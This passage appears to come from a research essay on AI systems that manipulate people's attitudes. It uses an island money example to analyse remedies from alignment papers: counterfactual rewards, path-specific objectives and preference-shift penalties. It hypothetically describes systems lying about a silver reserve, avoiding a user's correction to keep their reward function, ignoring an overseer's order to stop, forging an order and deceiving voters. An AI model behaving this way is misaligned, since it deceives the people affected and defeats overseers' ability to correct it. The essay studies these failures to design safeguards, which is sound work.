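Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of this design. The first takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, so it has a reason to protect the current one. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, it avoids the user who would correct it and keeps collecting rocks. The second plans as if the current function would guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and collects diamonds. On the island, both would accept the false story, because the current function already gives 1 for a count of 85.

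This remedy also depends on the reward function being private, but institutions often publish their goals. A central bank publishes its inflation target so that people will set prices and wages with the target in mind. If the islanders knew that a powerful system was working to make the tokens money, some of those who were waiting for others to accept the tokens might start accepting them for that reason alone. The system would then have a reason to advertise its goal, or even to change it to something more convincing.

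### Rewards the system can't influence

Everitt and colleagues also describe two ways a system can learn its goal from people without its own actions biasing the result. In direct learning, the system treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and people's instructions as evidence about it. It gains nothing by corrupting this evidence, because that would only make it worse at finding out what to do. With a counterfactual reward function, the system works out what goal people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that goal.

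Both methods protect the instruction, so the system can't get more reward by persuading the overseer to reward a count of 60. But the instruction is to have 80 people who accept tokens, and the system can still achieve that by lying to the islanders.

The counterfactual method could make the lie harder to stop. Everitt and colleagues note that such a system may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the harmless policy. If the overseer found the empty storehouse and ordered the system to end its campaign, the system could carry on, because under the harmless policy there would have been no false story and she would have had no reason to give that order. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting people change the learning process, and designing the system so that it has no reason to resist this. The overseer could then switch it to following her current instructions.

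Direct learning has a different weakness, because the designer has to specify in advance how people's instructions relate to what they want. If that specification is wrong, the system may dismiss a sound correction. Either method can also give the system a reason to seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating people by force.

### Judges from another future

Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that is supposed to acquire resources for people and leave them free to decide how to use those resources. The AI might find it easier to manipulate them into being pleased with whatever it achieved. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose that a person in one possible future evaluate a different future by asking the AI what would happen there. Making the inhabitants of the evaluated future easier to please then can't raise its score, because they aren't the judges.

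Suppose the judges are islanders from a future in which the system did nothing, so nobody has told them about any silver. If they ask whether the tokens are money in the false-story future, the correct answer is still yes, because 85 people in that future accept them. The separation protects the judges' verdict from manipulation, but the fact they are judging still depends on the attitudes of people the system has manipulated.

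The judges could also evaluate the whole future, asking whether the storehouse held silver and giving a lower score if it didn't. But 40 of the 100 islanders in their own future refuse tokens, and some of those 40 might give the honest reserve a low score too. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world being judged.

### Averaging over futures

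Some manipulation may be too subtle for any judge to recognise. Christiano and colleagues imagine that someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer, and five years later devotes himself to making paperclips. He sees nothing wrong with how he reached that decision. But he would have been equally happy beforehand to watch many other advertisements, and after almost all of them he would have thought the paperclips a bad idea. They propose averaging over possible worlds that looked equally good to him in advance. The proposal depends on manipulation being "rare by default", because manipulating someone requires choosing actions very carefully.

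This method works poorly for money, because chance often decides what becomes money. Suppose ten things on the island, including tokens, shells and beads, each have a one-in-ten chance of becoming money. Whichever one does, the islanders use something else in nine out of ten possible futures, so an overseer who distrusted rare outcomes would have to distrust every currency.

A short calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose a system campaigns for the tokens on one island in 100, and its campaigns succeed 90 per cent of the time. Without a campaign, the tokens have a 10 per cent chance. If the overseer learns only that the tokens have become money, the probability that there was a campaign is

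(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083.

The outcome raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. An honest campaign with the same success rate would raise it by the same amount. If the overseer didn't know which of the ten things a campaigner would favour, she would learn nothing from the outcome.

The paperclips are different because few people would arrive at that view by accident. If only one person in 100,000 did so without a manipulative advertisement, the same calculation would put the probability of manipulation above 99 per cent. Rarity is good evidence of manipulation when outcomes of that kind almost never arise in ordinary life, but people regularly come to use some object or other as money.

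It is also unclear which futures the overseer should include in the average. Christiano and colleagues use futures that look equally good in advance, but the overseer wants the tokens to be money, so futures in which they aren't money look worse to her. If she leaves those out, people accept the tokens in every remaining future, so their acceptance won't look unusual even if a lie caused it.

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which rarity is misleading. Suppose people slowly lose their judgement in any atmosphere except the normal one. Normal air is then the rare case, and averaging over possible atmospheres would favour the conclusions of people who had gone mad. They suggest letting other considerations overrule the average, such as how closely a situation resembles the conditions people are adapted to. The overseer could then object that islanders normally see refused tokens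 as well as accepted ones, and that the no-lie plan prevents this. But that objection is to how the system changed people's attitudes, and it would hold however common the outcome was.

### Removing the reward for one route

A designer can instead try to stop the system from benefiting from influencing people in a particular way. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer chooses a default action, works out what state the delicate part would be in after that action, and scores every other action as though it led to the same state for the delicate part.

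In a small test of the method, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and earns 10. A path-specific objective scores the short way as though he were still blocking it, so it is worth nothing and the agent takes the long way. If he ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short way.

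On the island, the result depends on what the designer treats as delicate.

| Delicate part | Score for false-story | Score for no-lie | Score for real-reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Acceptance of tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beliefs about silver | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What islanders see of the market | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If acceptance is delicate, the system can't earn any reward, because its task is to change acceptance. If beliefs about silver are delicate, the objective removes the reward for the lie, but also for the honest reserve, because it works through the same beliefs. Someone who objects to both manipulative plans would want scores of 0, 0 and 1, but no row gives them.

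The method can be more selective, because it works on individual arrows in a causal diagram. The designer could ignore the effect of the system's statements on beliefs about silver, but count the effect of the silver itself. An islander who visits a full storehouse would count, but one who only heard about it from the system would not. If only 10 of the 25 would have gone to look, though, the score would be based on 70 people and would be 0, so the system would have no reason to announce even a real reserve.

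The designer could also score each plan using the beliefs the islanders would have if the system had truthfully reported what was in the storehouse and shown them a fair sample of trades. This gives the desired scores of 0, 0 and 1, but it goes beyond what the method guarantees. *Path-Specific Objectives* requires that the values used for the delicate part not depend on the system's action, and a truthful report depends on whether the system has filled the storehouse. The system would again have an incentive to influence beliefs, but only by changing the facts they are about. The designer would also have to list every relevant belief. If she left out beliefs about the island's council, the system could forge an order from it.

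*Path-Specific Objectives* mentions market prices as another possible delicate part, because deliberately influencing a price may be illegal. A trading system can buy what it needs and move the price only as a side effect. This works because moving the price isn't the system's task, so the same approach would not suit a central bank that had to defend an exchange rate.

Even when the method removes an agent's incentive to change the delicate part, the agent may still change it by accident. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the path rule for instrumental goals to intentions, so removing the path also removes the intention, but accidental changes remain possible. *Path-Specific Objectives* found such accidental changes in a simulation of a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in their preferences, but even random recommendations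 caused some drift.

This makes conventions particularly difficult. If 79 islanders accept tokens, a careless remark by the system could persuade an 80th, and others who were waiting for 80 people to accept them would follow. *Path-Specific Objectives* calls a part of the world stable if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, but says that stability seems hard to prove.

### Penalising changes of mind

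A designer could also penalise the system for every change it makes to people's attitudes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They compare those changes with "safe shifts", such as the changes users would undergo with random recommendations, and penalise large differences. In their simulations, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 35 per cent worse on their measure than one that optimised only for the next click. The next-click recommender scored 40 per cent worse than one with the penalty.

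A simple version for the island would subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each person whose attitude the system changed. With a penalty of 0.01 per person, winning over 25 people leaves a reward of 0.75, while winning over 20 leaves 0.80. The system would therefore stop at exactly 80 people, and one change of mind would undo its work. With a penalty of 0.06 per person, the total penalty for winning over 20 would be 1.2, more than the reward, so the system would do nothing.

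Neither penalty distinguishes persuading people with a lie from persuading them with a silver reserve, because each depends on how many people change their minds, not on how the system persuades them. Carroll and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their method, which will penalise some harmless shifts because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete.

### Which of a person's attitudes should count

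*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks whose evaluation a system should maximise when it can change the people who do the evaluating, and compares eight objectives. An islander who dislikes tokens can illustrate how these differ. With her present attitude, each week of trading in tokens is worth −1 to her. If the system wins her over during the first week, each later week of trading in them is worth +1. Barter is worth 0 either way. The system plans for ten weeks, and her attitude wouldn't change without the system's influence.

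| Objective | Attitudes that decide the score | Score for winning her over |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones she has in each week | 8 |
| Final reward | The ones she ends up with | 10 |
| Initial reward | The ones she starts with | −10 |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the system | −10 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ones she has in each week, which the system may not change | Not allowed |
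| Myopic reward | The ones she has now, for this week only | −1 |
| Privileged reward | Whichever ones the designer considers correct | −10 or 10 |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may prefer that the system had done nothing | Not allowed |

Leaving her alone scores 0. Real-time and final reward favour changing her mind, privileged reward leaves the question to the designer, and the other five objectives rule it out. The scores are the same whether the system used a lie or real silver, because they measure only her attitudes. Carroll and colleagues similarly show that two stories can have the same mathematical structure even though the influence looks manipulative in one and desirable in the other.

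ParetoUD can separate the plans if the evaluation also covers whether silver backs the tokens. Suppose that, even with her original attitude, the islander would value a week of trading in tokens at +1 if she could really exchange them for silver. The real reserve would then be better than nothing under both her original and later attitudes. With her original attitude, she would still value tokens without silver at −1, so ParetoUD would allow the real-reserve plan and forbid the false-story and no-lie plans.

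ParetoUD's drawback is that it permits very little. In several of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it allows the system only to do nothing. They suggest their model could be extended to the combined preferences of a community. If every islander had to agree separately, one shopkeeper who preferred barter could veto an honest reserve that everyone else wanted.

Using people's initial attitudes carries the opposite danger of committing the system to an old institution. Suppose the tokens are already money, and years later the islanders begin to prefer shells. A system that judged the future by their earlier attitudes would have a reason to win them back to tokens. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Updating the system's information about what people want may not end the lock-in, since the people it has won back will ask it to protect the tokens.

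### Adding a condition to the goal

The most direct remedy is to change the instruction: the overseer could ask for at least 80 people to accept the tokens and add a condition on how they come to do so. Everitt and colleagues' history-based rewards suit such a condition because they depend on everything the system has done and observed, not just on the latest survey. At the extreme, the reward could be given only for one approved sequence of actions, such as filling the storehouse and then announcing it. But they observe that anyone who can specify the whole sequence would usually find it easier to program the system to carry it out.

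A useful condition has to leave the system some freedom, and each obvious candidate goes wrong somewhere.

| Condition | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The system says nothing false | It allows the no-lie plan, and also a locked chest of stones left where a gossip will see it |
| Nobody accepts tokens because of a false belief | It rules out honest money if people wrongly think money needs backing |
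| The system doesn't select what people see | It rules out ordinary advertising |
| At least 80 people would have accepted tokens had they known how the system was influencing them | Nobody can observe what they would have done |

The last condition is the disclosure test. It allows advertising that people see through and still find convincing, and it excludes the chest of stones. It also makes part of the goal a fact separate from the islanders' current attitudes, since persuading more of them today doesn't change what they would have done with full information. The system could still fake the evidence for that fact, but tamper detectors and honest answers to the overseer's questions could then help.

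For some conventions, though, the test has no single answer. If 25 people are waiting for others to accept tokens, the number who accept them could stay at 60 or rise to 85 under complete openness about the system's methods. Someone other than the system should decide which number the test assumes.

A condition on how acceptance arises can also block legitimate change. If the overseer allows only the ways islanders have come to accept money before, she rules out every honest method they haven't tried. If she allows new methods, she has to judge each one, and a capable system may find methods she can't understand well enough to judge.

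### Asking for what money is for

The overseer probably doesn't want money for its own sake. She could tell the system to make it easier for islanders to exchange goods, and measure how many of the exchanges they want to make actually take place. The system could then meet its goal without changing anybody's attitude to tokens, perhaps by running a noticeboard that matches people who have fish with people who have rope.

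A goal based on the purpose of money makes the lie less attractive only if people are likely to discover it. Suppose that barter allows 50 of every 100 exchanges people want to make in a week, and money allows 90. The false story keeps the figure at 90 for ten weeks, until somebody visits the storehouse. Distrust then reduces it to 30 for twenty weeks. The average over the thirty weeks is 50, no better than barter. But if nobody visits the storehouse, the false story does as well as the real reserve.

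It also brings back the original problem with signals, because the number of completed exchanges is a separate fact that a system could misreport. And people may disagree about what an institution is for. Islanders might value tokens because their grandparents carved them, and a system that optimized only for trade could replace the tokens with something more efficient.

The risk is greater for a presidency. A system whose goal was good government might conclude that it could choose a better president than voters would, even though elections exist partly to let people choose. Requiring an election adds a condition on how the president takes office, but the system could still get its choice elected by telling voters false stories.
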